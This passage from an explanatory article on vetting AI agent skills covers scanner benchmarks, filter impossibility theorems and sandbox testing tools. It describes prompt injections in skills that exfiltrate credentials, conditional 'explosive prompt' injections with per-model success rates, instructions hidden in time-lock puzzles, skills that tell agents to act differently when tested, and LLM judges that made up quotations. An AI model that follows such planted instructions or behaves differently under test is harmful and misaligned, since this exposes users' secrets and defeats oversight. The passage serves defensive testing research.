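| SkillFortify | 92% | one run, no model | 68% |

SCS had the highest average accuracy, at 85.6 percent against 83.1 percent for AI-Infra-Guard. That lead comes entirely from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which AI-Infra-Guard did badly. Averaged over the other four models, AI-Infra-Guard was very slightly ahead. The stronger argument for SCS is that its results depend less on the choice of model and take fewer tokens to produce. It used 13.7 million tokens on the benchmark, or about 59,000 per skill, while AI-Infra-Guard used more than four times as many.

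Most of the other scanners flagged nearly all the malicious skills, but also more than half of the benign ones. Li and colleagues similarly found that public scanners wrongly flagged 28 to 54 percent of the benign skills in one of their benchmarks. They also found that rewriting a skill to look different without changing what it does can defeat many static scans.

### 627 malicious skills

For a larger test, Zhao and colleagues collected 66,157 skills from ClawHub on 20 April 2026. SCS flagged 2,473 of them. The team ran each flagged skill in a sandbox with fake files and credentials, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1 percent of the collection.

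Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills, one 354 and the other 198. Without those accounts, 75 malicious skills remain, or roughly one in 900. When the team checked again on 15 July, ClawHub had removed everything malicious from both accounts. Only 23 of the 627 skills could still be identified on the site, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

The share is far below the 8 to 12 percent that Koi reported in February. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because ClawHub had grown about sixfold since Koi's later count and had presumably removed some of the skills Koi found. The 627 is a minimum, because nobody checked the 63,684 skills that SCS passed. A flagged skill that wasn't confirmed may still be unsafe, since the agent may have refused to load it or never reached the suspicious step.

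SCS flagged far fewer skills on ClawHub than its benchmark results suggested it would. On the benchmark, it wrongly flagged 24 percent of benign skills. At that rate, it would have raised more than 15,000 false alarms on ClawHub, but it flagged fewer than 2,500 skills in total. One possible reason is that some of the benchmark's benign skills came from the most-installed ones on ClawHub, which may do more than the average upload and so look more dangerous.

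About a quarter of the skills that SCS flagged turned out to be malicious. In an earlier study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, which *SkillSecurer* summarises, their tool flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills, but they confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about one in 27. The studies used different collections and may have used different standards of proof, so these figures don't show which tool is better. But in both studies, most flagged skills were never confirmed as malicious. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would probably remove many harmless ones. It would do better to use the scan to choose which skills to run in a sandbox.

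### Rice's theorem

Better scanners will make fewer mistakes, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any scanner could make none. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, such as ever deleting a file, unless all programs have that property or none do.

A perfect malware detector is impossible because it could determine whether any program finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in a harmless simulation and deletes the user's files if P finishes. The new program does harm only if P finishes, so checking it for malware would also determine whether P finishes.

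*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A prompt can contain a program, or English instructions that amount to one. A filter that correctly judged every prompt by its consequences would have to do the same for every program, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and prompts of limited length. They argue that predicting what programs do is still hard in practice, as decades of work on virus detection have shown. That's fair, but this argument rests on experience rather than on the theorem.

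Rice's theorem rules out only a scanner that gives the right answer for every program. A marketplace could also reject anything too complicated to analyse, accepting only skills made of simple instructions that its scanner can fully analyse, though this would turn away many honest authors.

### A filter that allows everything or nothing

Glukhov and colleagues have a second result that does apply to outputs of limited length. It concerns filters that block a model's output because of its meaning. They start from the principle that a forbidden text should also be forbidden in any code the recipient can decode. They assume that the model can do the encoding and that the filter's operator doesn't know which codes the recipient knows.

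Suppose an agent can send only three messages: "The meeting is at noon", "The meeting is at one" and "The safe's code is 4071". A filter allows the first two and blocks the third. Suppose also that the recipient may have a codebook that swaps the message about noon with the message about the safe. The filter can't determine whether "The meeting is at noon" refers to a meeting or the safe, so it has to block the message. Another codebook could swap "The meeting is at one" with the message about the safe, so the filter has to block everything unless it allowed all three messages to begin with.

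The general proof works the same way. Σⁿ is the set of all outputs up to length n, and P is the set of permitted ones. If P is neither empty nor all of Σⁿ, there is a permitted text x and a forbidden text y. Some invertible transformation g turns y into x. The recipient may know how to undo g and recover y from x, so x must also be forbidden, which is a contradiction. Hence P is either empty or equal to Σⁿ.

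This proof is valid, but it depends on a very strict standard: the filter must block any message that some codebook could give a forbidden meaning. Whoever wrote the codebook in the example already knew the safe's code, but a thief who didn't know it could prepare a codebook with a different harmless sentence for each of the 10,000 possible codes, so the danger is real. A filter that can't stop this thief may still stop attackers who haven't prepared a codebook. Glukhov and colleagues expect attackers to rely mostly on general methods such as encryption. Encrypted text usually looks scrambled, and a filter can refuse scrambled text if its operator accepts losing some harmless messages.

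Glukhov and colleagues also note that this result doesn't cover a filter that examines the input and output together, or one that looks inside the model. That matters for skills because an agent won't normally encode a stolen file unless told to, and a static scan might find that instruction in the skill. Taint tracking can also help, since a label can follow data through an encoding step whatever the result looks like.

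Another option is to limit the model to a fixed list of approved outputs, but Glukhov and colleagues show that even two permitted outputs can leak a secret over many answers. An attacker can treat one output as 0 and the other as 1 and have the model spell out the secret one bit at a time. A 16-character password, at eight bits per character, would take 128 answers.

### Instructions locked in a puzzle

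Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. They argue this is the realistic case because a filter as powerful as the model could do the model's job, and someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which a person can make quickly but nobody can solve quickly. The best-known kind, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, starts with two secret prime numbers and their product n. The solver receives n and a number r, and has to square r repeatedly, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n.

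If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. With r as 2 and t as 10, the solver gets 4, then 16, then 25 (the remainder of 256), and reaches 16 after ten squarings. The puzzle's maker can use a shortcut because she knows the primes. She calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and raises 2 to the power of 4 to get 16. In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and t is huge. Cryptographers believe, though nobody has proved it, that a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

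An attacker can encrypt a harmful instruction using the answer to a slow-to-solve puzzle as the key. Together, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like a string of random bits. The attacker then has a language model write an ordinary prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers that normally help choose each word. Because the bits look random, the prompt reads like any other. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, then decrypts and follows the instruction. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can do barely better than guessing which prompts contain a hidden instruction.

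Ball and colleagues prove that for any model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a modified model that can be attacked in this way. The modified model behaves like the original on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary use would be unlikely to reveal the change. The proof assumes that puzzles of this kind are slow to solve.

The theorem applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. Formally, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. A filter that takes a tenth of the model's time is not covered, because its running time grows in proportion to t.

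A more serious limitation is that the modified model exists only to make the proof work. It searches every prompt for hidden bits and solves any puzzle it finds, which no ordinary model is known to do. Ball and colleagues admit this behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control digital money), which exploited a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The comparison justifies caution but isn't evidence that existing models have the weakness.

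They also prove a version in which the model and the attacker share a secret key. In that version, even a filter that runs for longer than the model will fail, as long as it doesn't have time to break the encryption. This could describe a model that somebody sabotaged during training, which a company may find harder to rule out for another developer's model than for its own.

### Harm that depends on the world

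In a separate theorem in the same paper, Ball and colleagues consider filters that read the model's output as well as the prompt, and that may run for longer than the model. They show that for any model there is a second model that produces harmful outputs which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's outputs.

The proof relies on an unusual definition of harm. An "oracle" that neither the model nor the filter can consult determines whether a text is harmful. It stands for what happens when somebody acts on the text in the real world. In the proof, each harmful output contains a time-lock puzzle that would take the filter far too long to solve, and the oracle classifies the output by the puzzle's solution. The filter therefore fails because the proof defines harm by something the filter cannot compute in time.

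Some real harms are a little like this. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that saves money by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. A reviewer might approve the plan and discover the problem only after the company had followed it. The theorem is much less relevant to an agent's tool calls. If an agent uploads auth.json to a stranger's server, a reviewer can recognise the harm without an oracle, provided the harness records which file the agent read and where it sent the contents.

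### What the theorems mean for a defender

Neither paper measures how often ordinary filters fail. SCS caught 95 percent of the malicious skills in its benchmark, and neither paper implies that this figure should be lower. The theorems count against a vendor's claim that a scanner will catch every harmful prompt and never block a harmless one.

Some designs don't depend on recognising harmful text. If an agent can only return one of 20 approved replies, a defender can check all 20 in advance, and a hidden instruction can at most change which one the agent picks. The restriction makes the agent much less useful, but it may be acceptable for a narrow task such as sorting support requests.

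Ball and colleagues' first theorem is a reason to watch the model itself, since the theorem only covers filters that are much faster than the model, and a trial run takes as long as the model does. If the model solves a puzzle and follows the instruction inside, the resulting tool calls appear in the trace, so the tester doesn't have to solve the puzzle. A static scan may not use much less compute than a trial run, given that AI-Infra-Guard used more than 200,000 tokens per skill. But each version of a skill needs only one scan, whereas the tester needs many runs.

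## Staging a trial run

The simplest trial run of the file-tidying skill would be to install it, ask the agent to tidy a folder, and record what happens. This would probably find nothing, because the forwarding rule takes effect only if there is a .json file to match and the agent opens the resource file that contains the rule. In Li and colleagues' experiment with their tool, SkillSentry, untargeted testing of this kind caught 8 percent of the malicious skills in one benchmark and 4 percent in another.

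A tester can do much better by working out what the skill might do, then staging a run with the request, files and accounts it would need to do it.

### Runtime Skill Audit, step by step

Lan and Xiao built Runtime Skill Audit (RSA) to stage trial runs of OpenClaw skills automatically. Language models plan the tests and judge the results. For the file-tidying skill, RSA would work roughly as follows.

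1. **Profile the skill.** A model reads the skill and a static scanner's findings, then lists the tools the skill might use or influence, such as those for files, shell commands, web access and memory. The profile also covers the skill's apparent purpose, the sensitive data within reach, and any known attack patterns it resembles. It doesn't decide whether the skill is malicious. Here it should note the rule that selects .json files and sends them somewhere.
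2. **Write a task.** A model writes a request that a real user might make, such as tidying a project folder, and avoids anything that sounds like a security test.
3. **Build the environment.** RSA creates the files, saved memories and mock accounts that the task calls for, in a sandbox with no other skill enabled. For this skill, it would add an auth.json file with invented login details. The file is a decoy, meaning a fake secret, account or service that a tester plants to see whether anything touches it.
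4. **Run the agent.** RSA records the agent's messages, tool calls and refusals, the files it reads and writes, its network requests, and any changes to its memory.
5. **Repair failed runs.** If a run breaks down before reaching the behavior under test, a model diagnoses the problem and tries again, up to a fixed limit. It can revise the task, add missing files, allow more time, fix a script's permissions, or turn on network access.
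6. **Assign a verdict.** A model reads the trace and chooses "benign executed", "harmful blocked", "harmful executed" or "uncertain", citing the events that support its choice.

If the agent uploads the decoy, the verdict is "harmful executed". If it finds the rule and refuses to follow it, the verdict is "harmful blocked", and RSA still treats the skill as malicious. If it never opens the resource file, the verdict should be "uncertain", since the lack of an upload is no evidence about the rule. The repair step matters because a run that crashes early can also leave as clean a record as a harmless skill.

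The choice of task matters as much as the decoy. In the earlier invented example, putting a .json file in every folder raised the upload rate from 1 to 10 percent, but the agent still opened the resource file in only half the runs. A task that led it to open the file every time would raise the rate to 20 percent.

One of Lan and Xiao's cases shows that a trial run can expose a harmful script even when the agent doesn't execute it. A skill for summarising report notes contained a script that would send the agent's login profile to an outside server. The agent opened the script, saw what it did and refused to run it, so RSA returned "harmful blocked". That verdict is right, because another model might have run the script. But RSA's evidence was the script's code, which appeared in the trace only because the agent had opened the file. A good static scan could have found the same code.

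### How well RSA did

Lan and Xiao tested RSA on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills. It caught 88 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the benign ones, for an accuracy of 90 percent. The best static scanner in the comparison caught 70 percent and wrongly flagged 12 percent. Lan and Xiao give its accuracy as 77 percent, although those rates work out to 79. The same scanner with a language model as judge caught 98 percent of the malicious skills but flagged 90 percent of the benign ones.

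These are small samples. RSA caught 44 of 50 malicious skills, so its true recall could plausibly be from about 76 to 94 percent. Its four false alarms are compatible with a false-positive rate of 3 to 19 percent. The malicious skills were also built from attack benchmarks, so they may not resemble what attackers upload to a marketplace. RSA relied partly on known attack patterns and lessons from earlier runs. Without these, recall fell to 82 percent and the false-positive rate doubled to 16 percent.

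In a second experiment, an automated attacker rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds. In each round it made four variants of a skill, all with the same harmful goal, and kept the one that looked least suspicious to static scanners. Both scanners in this test had caught all 20 originals, but one caught none after the first round and the other caught none after the second. RSA caught 19 or 20 in every round.

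This is good evidence that disguises made for scanners don't work against RSA. It is weaker evidence that RSA would withstand an attacker who targets it, because the rewriting process optimised against the scanners' scores, not RSA's verdicts. Such an attacker might look for conditions that RSA's tasks rarely create.

### Real, mocked and emulated tools

A skill for sorting email can't do much in a sandbox without an email account, but connecting a real account would expose that account to the harm the sandbox is meant to prevent. Testers can instead use real software running in isolation, mock tools written in code, or tools that a language model emulates.

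*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, mostly takes the first approach. Its agents work in a Linux container with a real file system and shell, where commands can partly fail and earlier actions affect later ones, as on an ordinary computer. External services still need controlled imitations, so the framework provides local mail and web services that can't reach anyone outside.

RSA uses mocks for applications that its sandbox can't run. A fake Gmail command, for example, gives fixed replies and records how the skill tried to use it. Making a mock behave enough like the original is difficult. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked code-based copies of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. The developers had studied how the real tools behaved, and their copies reproduced the specific error codes and formats. Copies based only on the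 documentation tended to return generic errors. An agent that receives an unfamiliar error may give up before it reaches the harmful step.

Writing a mock for every service takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this work by using a language model to simulate the tools. If the agent orders a bank transfer, the emulator writes a plausible reply from the bank. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which used ToolEmu to study when agents should quit a task, describes toolkits for payments, health records, door locks and traffic control. ToolEmu also has an adversarial emulator that sets up situations in which the agent is likely to fail.

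Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that even the safest agent in the ToolEmu study failed 23.9 percent of the time. Of the failures that ToolEmu identified, 68.8 percent were valid real-world risks, so nearly a third may have been caused by the emulation or the grading. Across the 40 benchmarks they surveyed, they also found that the realism of the environment systematically affects how safe agents appear.

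Newer models are still unreliable emulators. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the current state of a simulated application, a tool call, and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and the application's new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right almost every time. But DeepSeek-V3.2 got the whole state right in only 22 percent of cases when the call changed one or two items, 8.5 percent when it changed three to six, and 4 percent when it changed seven or more.

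DeepSeek's replies were much better than its record-keeping. With one or two changes, 80 percent of its replies were correct, so an agent would often get a proper confirmation even though the application's records were now wrong. Liu and colleagues accepted only exact matches and ran the models without extended reasoning, so the emulators may be more useful than these figures suggest.

Still, mistakes of this kind could easily spoil a trial run. Suppose the agent moves auth.json to a new folder, but the emulator's later output doesn't reflect the move. The skill's rule then searches the new folder, finds no .json files and uploads nothing. For files and shell commands, a container takes little effort to set up and avoids the problem. Emulation is better suited to an obscure service that nobody has time to imitate in code, or to a first look before more realistic testing. *Towards trustworthy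 agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends testing with emulated services before giving an agent access to real ones.

### Honey worlds

It can be hard to tell why an agent opened a decoy file. If it opens a decoy auth.json while tidying the folder, the skill may have told it to, or the agent may open every file to see where it belongs. Li and colleagues designed SkillSentry to separate these explanations by comparing runs with and without the skill, in what they call a honey world.

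SkillSentry first infers a "capability contract", a list of the resources and actions that the skill's advertised task requires. A skill can't extend the contract by requesting more permissions. SkillSentry then searches the skill's instructions and scripts for anything that might go beyond the contract. For each suspected violation, it writes a test plan with the possible trigger, the expected action, and the evidence that would prove the action happened. A model checks every plan against the skill's text and discards any that the text doesn't support.

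Next, SkillSentry builds two environments. The ordinary world contains only what the task needs, and the honey world adds the smallest decoy that the test plan calls for. The agent does the same task in both worlds, once with the skill and once without it. With the file-tidying skill, the four runs might look like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world: photographs only | Agent sorts the photographs | Agent sorts the photographs |
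| Honey world: photographs and a decoy auth.json | Agent sorts everything | Agent sorts everything and uploads auth.json |

SkillSentry ignores anything the agent also does without the skill, so only the upload remains. It then checks that the upload was completed, that something in the skill's text explains it, and that tidying files doesn't require it. Touching the decoy alone isn't enough for a verdict of "unsafe". If the agent never reaches the behavior under test, SkillSentry returns "unresolved" rather than a pass. This matters for a rule the agent follows only occasionally, because one set of four runs will usually miss it.

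One skill in Li and colleagues' tests was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter, a scanner that relies on a language model's judgment, accepted that description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the cleanup folder and ran the task without confirming anything. The files disappeared when the skill was on but not when it was off.

On two benchmarks that mixed malicious and benign skills, SkillSentry caught 96 and 95 percent of the malicious ones, with false-positive rates of 4 and 2 percent. Skill Vetter did slightly better on the second benchmark, so running the skills doesn't always beat reading them. But on four sets of skills that attackers had disguised, Skill Vetter caught at most 22 percent of the malicious skills in any set, while SkillSentry caught at least 76 percent. SkillSentry also wrongly flagged up to 18 percent of the benign ones.

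Li and colleagues also tested SkillSentry with parts removed. Without decoys, recall on the two mixed benchmarks fell to 80 and 84 percent, the same as with static analysis alone. When SkillSentry ran skills without first analysing their text, recall fell to 8 and 4 percent. Most of the recall and false-positive figures for the reduced versions on these benchmarks are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests samples of about 25 malicious and 25 benign skills. Small differences between these figures therefore mean little, but the drop to 8 and 4 percent is too large to attribute to small samples.

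The full process took about two minutes and 195,000 tokens per skill on one benchmark. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, AI-Infra-Guard used about as many tokens for a static scan, so a staged run need not use many more than a thorough reading. Time and token use would rise quickly if a tester repeated the four runs dozens of times to catch rare behavior.

### A condition met one turn later

A decoy helps if the harmful instruction depends on a file, but the instruction can also depend on something the user says later in the conversation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of delayed injection, which it calls an explosive prompt. The prompt sits in a document that the agent reads for an ordinary task, and it tells the agent to act only when a particular condition holds.

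The main experiment used 896 matched pairs of injections. The injections in each pair had the same harmful goal and appeared in the same document, but one gave a direct instruction and the other made the instruction conditional on a later message. Every test had two turns. In the first, the user asked for something harmless, such as a summary of some emails, and the agent read the document. In the second, the user sent a message that met the condition. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the harmful tool call and the call ran in a simulated bank, travel, Slack or office application.

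Across seven models, the conditional version succeeded in an average of 16.5 percent of tests and the direct version in 2.4 percent. The results for each model show what a tester would miss by stopping after the first turn.

| Model | Direct instruction, both turns | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
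| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 2.6% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

A one-turn test of Grok-4.20 would have found harm in about three runs per thousand, but the rate over two turns was about one in three. More one-turn runs wouldn't reveal the higher rate, because the condition holds only in the second turn. The direct instructions never succeeded in the second turn on any model, so the extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference.

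The most effective conditions were ordinary remarks people use to end a conversation, such as thanking the agent. On Grok-4.20, these set off the harmful action in 60 percent of tests, compared with 19 percent for conditions related to the agent's tasks. A tester can cover them with little extra work by continuing each trial run for a few more turns and ending it as a real user would. Szczepaniak and colleagues note that an attacker could also use a date, an employer or the user's job as the condition, though they didn't test these separately.

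Szczepaniak and colleagues also tried 30 conditional and 30 direct attacks on each of nine products, including Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. The conditional attacks succeeded 43 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the product, and the direct ones at most 3 percent. With only 30 trials, the true rate behind a 43 percent result could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 61 percent. Several products ran small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, so the rates may not apply to the same products with stronger models. The researchers acknowledge that better-designed direct attacks might narrow the gap.

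### A detector for delayed instructions

A delayed instruction has to state its condition somewhere, so Szczepaniak and colleagues propose looking for that condition before the agent reads the document. Their detector, DeFuse, is a small classifier that scores overlapping 15-word passages and gives the document the highest score. On Llama-3.3-70B, conditional attacks succeeded 34.3 percent of the time with no defence and 3.0 percent of the time with DeFuse, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of harmless text. At a much stricter threshold, with hardly any false alarms, 25.8 percent of attacks still succeeded.

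Long documents cause more false alarms because each passage is another chance for one. If each harmless passage has a 1 percent chance of being flagged, a harmless 2,000-word document of about 400 passages would have a 98 percent chance of being flagged. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set the threshold on emails and applied it to long government reports, DeFuse flagged 84 percent of the harmless ones. An operator would have to adjust the threshold for document length.

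DeFuse also detects instructions by how their conditions are phrased, and Szczepaniak and colleagues haven't tested it against an attacker who rewrites the condition to avoid detection. Until someone does, the 3.0 percent figure applies only to attacks like the ones they generated. DeFuse is a poor fit for skills because legitimate skills are full of instructions about what to do when the user says something, which web pages rarely need.

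### When the test agent doesn't follow the instruction

Even if every condition holds, the test agent may not do what the prompt says. If it refuses, the sandbox's fake files stay intact, but the tester may not see the harm the prompt could cause. This is one source of the coverage gap, which is all the behavior a prompt could cause that no trial run has triggered.

Ji and colleagues found the gap when they examined the failures of SkillDetonate, their tool for running skills in a sandbox and tracking sensitive data. It caught about 87 percent of real malicious skills. They classified every skill it missed, and in most cases the agent had read the malicious instruction but not carried it out. Others needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox didn't provide. The few remaining skills ran past the 15-minute limit.

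Better engineering can supply accounts and time, but the main cause is harder to fix. SkillDetonate judges a skill by its effects on files, programs and the network, and an instruction that the agent ignores has no such effects. *SkillHarm* reports a similar problem in attack research, where many apparent failures occurred because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, not because it resisted the attack.

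A cautious model can therefore make a poor test agent. A marketplace that tested skills only with Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped the fake installations in Trend Micro's study, could pass malware on to users of a more compliant model such as GPT-4o. RSA reduces this risk by counting a refusal as evidence against the skill, if the agent noticed the harmful instruction and the trace records that it did. SkillSentry requires a completed effect, so a refusal should leave its test unresolved. Neither approach helps if the agent skips the instruction without comment and the evaluator doesn't notice.

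### Ways to narrow the gap

Varying the tasks is the most obvious remedy. Different requests lead the agent to different parts of a skill, and different users, dates and files can meet different conditions. But six requests, five kinds of folder, four user roles and three dates make 360 combinations, and running each one 30 times would take 10,800 runs. Lan and Xiao, and Li and colleagues, avoid most of this work by using the skill's own text to choose what to test, though they may never test a trigger that the initial analysis overlooks.

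Repeated runs help when the agent follows an instruction only some of the time. If the model refuses every time, the tester will probably learn more by rewording the request or switching to a more compliant model.

Ji and colleagues suggest training a "force-execution agent" that would follow every branch of a skill's instructions, including those that an ordinary agent would refuse or consider irrelevant. Malware analysts already use a similar method, forcing a program to run code that would normally run only with a particular input or on a particular machine. If a skill acts only on a certain date, the agent would carry out the instruction as if that date had arrived.

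The idea is promising, but Ji and colleagues haven't built such an agent, and its results would be hard to interpret. A benign skill may include an instruction to delete old backups if the user asks for more disk space. An agent that follows every branch would delete them without the request, and the trace would look like an attack. The tester would still have to decide whether the condition makes the action acceptable. Instructions can also contradict each other or leave the next step to the agent's judgment, so it isn't always clear what following every branch would mean.

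A force-execution agent also couldn't measure risk to users, since it would carry out instructions that their models might refuse. It would be most useful for finding harmful branches, which a tester could then try with the models people use. The sandbox would have to be especially strong, because this agent would follow almost any instruction in a hostile prompt.

### Prompts that check for a test

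A prompt can also ask the model to act differently if it thinks it is being tested. Malware authors have to write code that recognises a sandbox, but a skill's author can leave that to the agent, which may notice an empty inbox, a user with no history or a password file that looks invented. Ji and colleagues add that a skill may instead tell the agent to stop, postpone the task or leave out the harmful part.

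A trial run is harder to recognize as a test when the sandbox is realistic, mock services respond properly, and decoys suit the supposed user. SkillSentry adds only one small decoy at a time, which probably helps too, since a folder full of tempting secrets looks like a trap. Ji and colleagues also recommend varying the environment and the wording of the request, but they argue that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behavior.

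A static scan is useful here, because a skill for tidying files has no obvious reason to check whether it is running in a test. If a scan finds such an instruction, a marketplace could reject the skill even after many clean runs. The scan will catch only skills that mention tests explicitly, because a condition can separate tests from ordinary use without mentioning them.

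## Reading what happened in a trial run

Suppose a trial run of the file-tidying skill ends just after the agent writes that it will send auth.json for review. The tester can't yet tell whether the file left the sandbox. The agent may never have made the tool call, the harness may have refused it, or the upload may have failed because no server was running at the other end.

### Four kinds of evidence

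A trace can contain four kinds of evidence about the upload, and it's easy to read too much into any of them.

| Evidence | Example from the file-tidying skill | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What the model says | The agent writes that it will send auth.json | Whether it went on to do so |
| What the model tries | A tool call to upload the file | Whether the harness carried out the call |
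| What the harness blocks | A log entry for a refused upload | Whether the upload would have worked |
| What the operating system records | A program opened auth.json, then contacted an outside address | Whether the user wanted this |

The model's statements are weak evidence of harm, because they can describe steps that the model never took, either as plans or as completed actions. But if the agent doesn't follow the forwarding rule, its statements are the only evidence of whether it recognised a threat or just overlooked the rule.

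A tool call is stronger evidence than the model's text because the harness acts on it, but it shows only an attempt. If the action was not completed, the tester should note what stopped it. A harness that blocks an upload under a fixed rule will block the same call from any model, but if the model declined to make the call, another model might make it.

Ordinary software keeps the operating system's records, so a skill can't change them just by persuading the model to write something misleading. These records show which files a program opened and which addresses it contacted, but not why, or whether a skill slanted the agent's advice. Testers therefore need records from both the operating system and the agent. Permiso's *Introducing SandyClaw* describes a commercial sandbox that keeps both.

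A useful test report counts announced, attempted, blocked and completed actions separately. In 30 runs, the agent might announce the upload 12 times and make the tool call nine times. If the harness blocked three of those calls and the network records confirm five uploads, one call remains unexplained and someone should investigate it.

### 5,629 runs and one confirmed execution

These counts can differ greatly. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) took 471 Linux attack commands from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which gave 2,826 skills. Each skill instructed the agent to run its command as a required check before starting work.

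The team tested two coding agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Each agent received a folder containing one of the skills and a request to build a simple web app. The agents could act without approval, and each run ended after 120 seconds. 5,629 runs produced a usable transcript.

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent committed to running the command or reported that it had run it. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 96 percent of runs with Gemini CLI and 74 percent with Qwen Code, for 4,786 successful runs in total. The team also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the agent's stated intentions, by logging commands that reached the shell (the program that executes them) and searching the transcripts for signs that the planted command had run. They could confirm that it had in only one run.

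Yang and colleagues blame the test setup, saying that the time limit often cut the agent off after it had announced the command but before the command had finished, and that the sandbox restricted what agents could write. This is plausible, but the sandbox or the logging may have mattered more than the time limit. They chose 120 seconds because preliminary runs had shown that both agents could read the skill and either run the command or decline it in that time. The study can't separate these causes.

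Counting only confirmed executions puts the attacks' success rate at about 0.02 percent of runs, while treating declared intent as harm puts it at 85 percent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the command would run on a developer's own computer, where nothing stops the agent after two minutes. The 85 percent figure does show that the agents usually accepted the instruction, which is reason enough to reject the skills. To estimate the damage, a tester would need longer runs in a sandbox where the commands can finish.

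The other 843 runs are also easy to misread. In 421 of them, the agent never mentioned the planted instruction. In 236, it mentioned the check but neither agreed nor refused to run it, and in 74 it dismissed the check as irrelevant to the web app. The agent explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 112 runs, or 2 percent of all the runs. Counting all 843 as successful defences would therefore overstate how often the agents noticed the danger.

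### When judges disagree about a transcript

Deciding whether an agent has committed to running a command takes judgment, and 5,629 transcripts are a lot for people to read. Yang and colleagues used three small language models as judges and took the majority verdict. For Gemini CLI, the judges' estimates of the success rate ranged from 88 to 97 percent. For Qwen Code, the estimates were 95, 72 and 22 percent, and the judges' agreement on individual runs was no better than chance. Gemini CLI typically announced that it would run the command, while Qwen Code often mentioned the check and then moved on to the web app.

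Each judge had to quote a line from the transcript to support a finding of success, but in early runs one judge made up the quotation for most of the successes it reported. Yang and colleagues therefore used software to discard any finding unless the whole quoted line, or at least six consecutive words of it, appeared in the transcript. Another rule overturned findings that rested on a refusal, such as a sentence in which the agent denied having run the check.

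One of the researchers labelled 240 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges had disagreed on 220 of these, and the majority verdict matched the researcher's in about 94 percent of the disputed cases. This agreement supports the overall rates, though it relies on one person's reading. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, to settle the disputed cases didn't improve the results. The model tended to judge whether the command had eventually run instead of whether the agent had committed to running it.

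### Markers in place of secrets

Ji and colleagues designed SkillDetonate to reach a verdict using fixed policies instead of a judge. An ordinary agent runs the skill in a container, and the policies determine whether the recorded file and network activity is malicious. In their tests, the agent was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model.

A skill can unpack or write a second set of instructions while it runs, and these may contain the harmful part. SkillDetonate therefore watches the skill's folder for new files whose type suggests they contain instructions. When one appears, it gives the file to the agent to carry out in the same session, as if it had come with the skill. Ji and colleagues call this closure lift, where the "closure" is the set of files that came with the skill plus any that the skill creates in its own folder.

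SkillDetonate also controls what the agent sees when it opens a file. Files in the skill's own folder open normally. If the file is on a list of sensitive files, such as login keys, the agent receives a marker such as #data7 instead of the contents. Any other file appears not to exist. The real secret therefore never reaches the agent, and each marker identifies the read that produced it.

The markers let SkillDetonate do taint tracking across the whole run. It records which programs read and write which files, and once a program has read marked data, everything it writes afterwards carries the label. The label doesn't depend on a file's contents, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't remove it. SkillDetonate also labels values inside a program, in case the program encodes a secret and sends it without writing a file.

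The model's context is harder to track because nobody can follow a piece of data through the model's calculations. SkillDetonate avoids this problem by showing the model only the marker. If #data7 appears in a later tool call, it must have come from the sensitive file. This works as long as the model copies the marker unchanged.

Two policies turn these records into a verdict:

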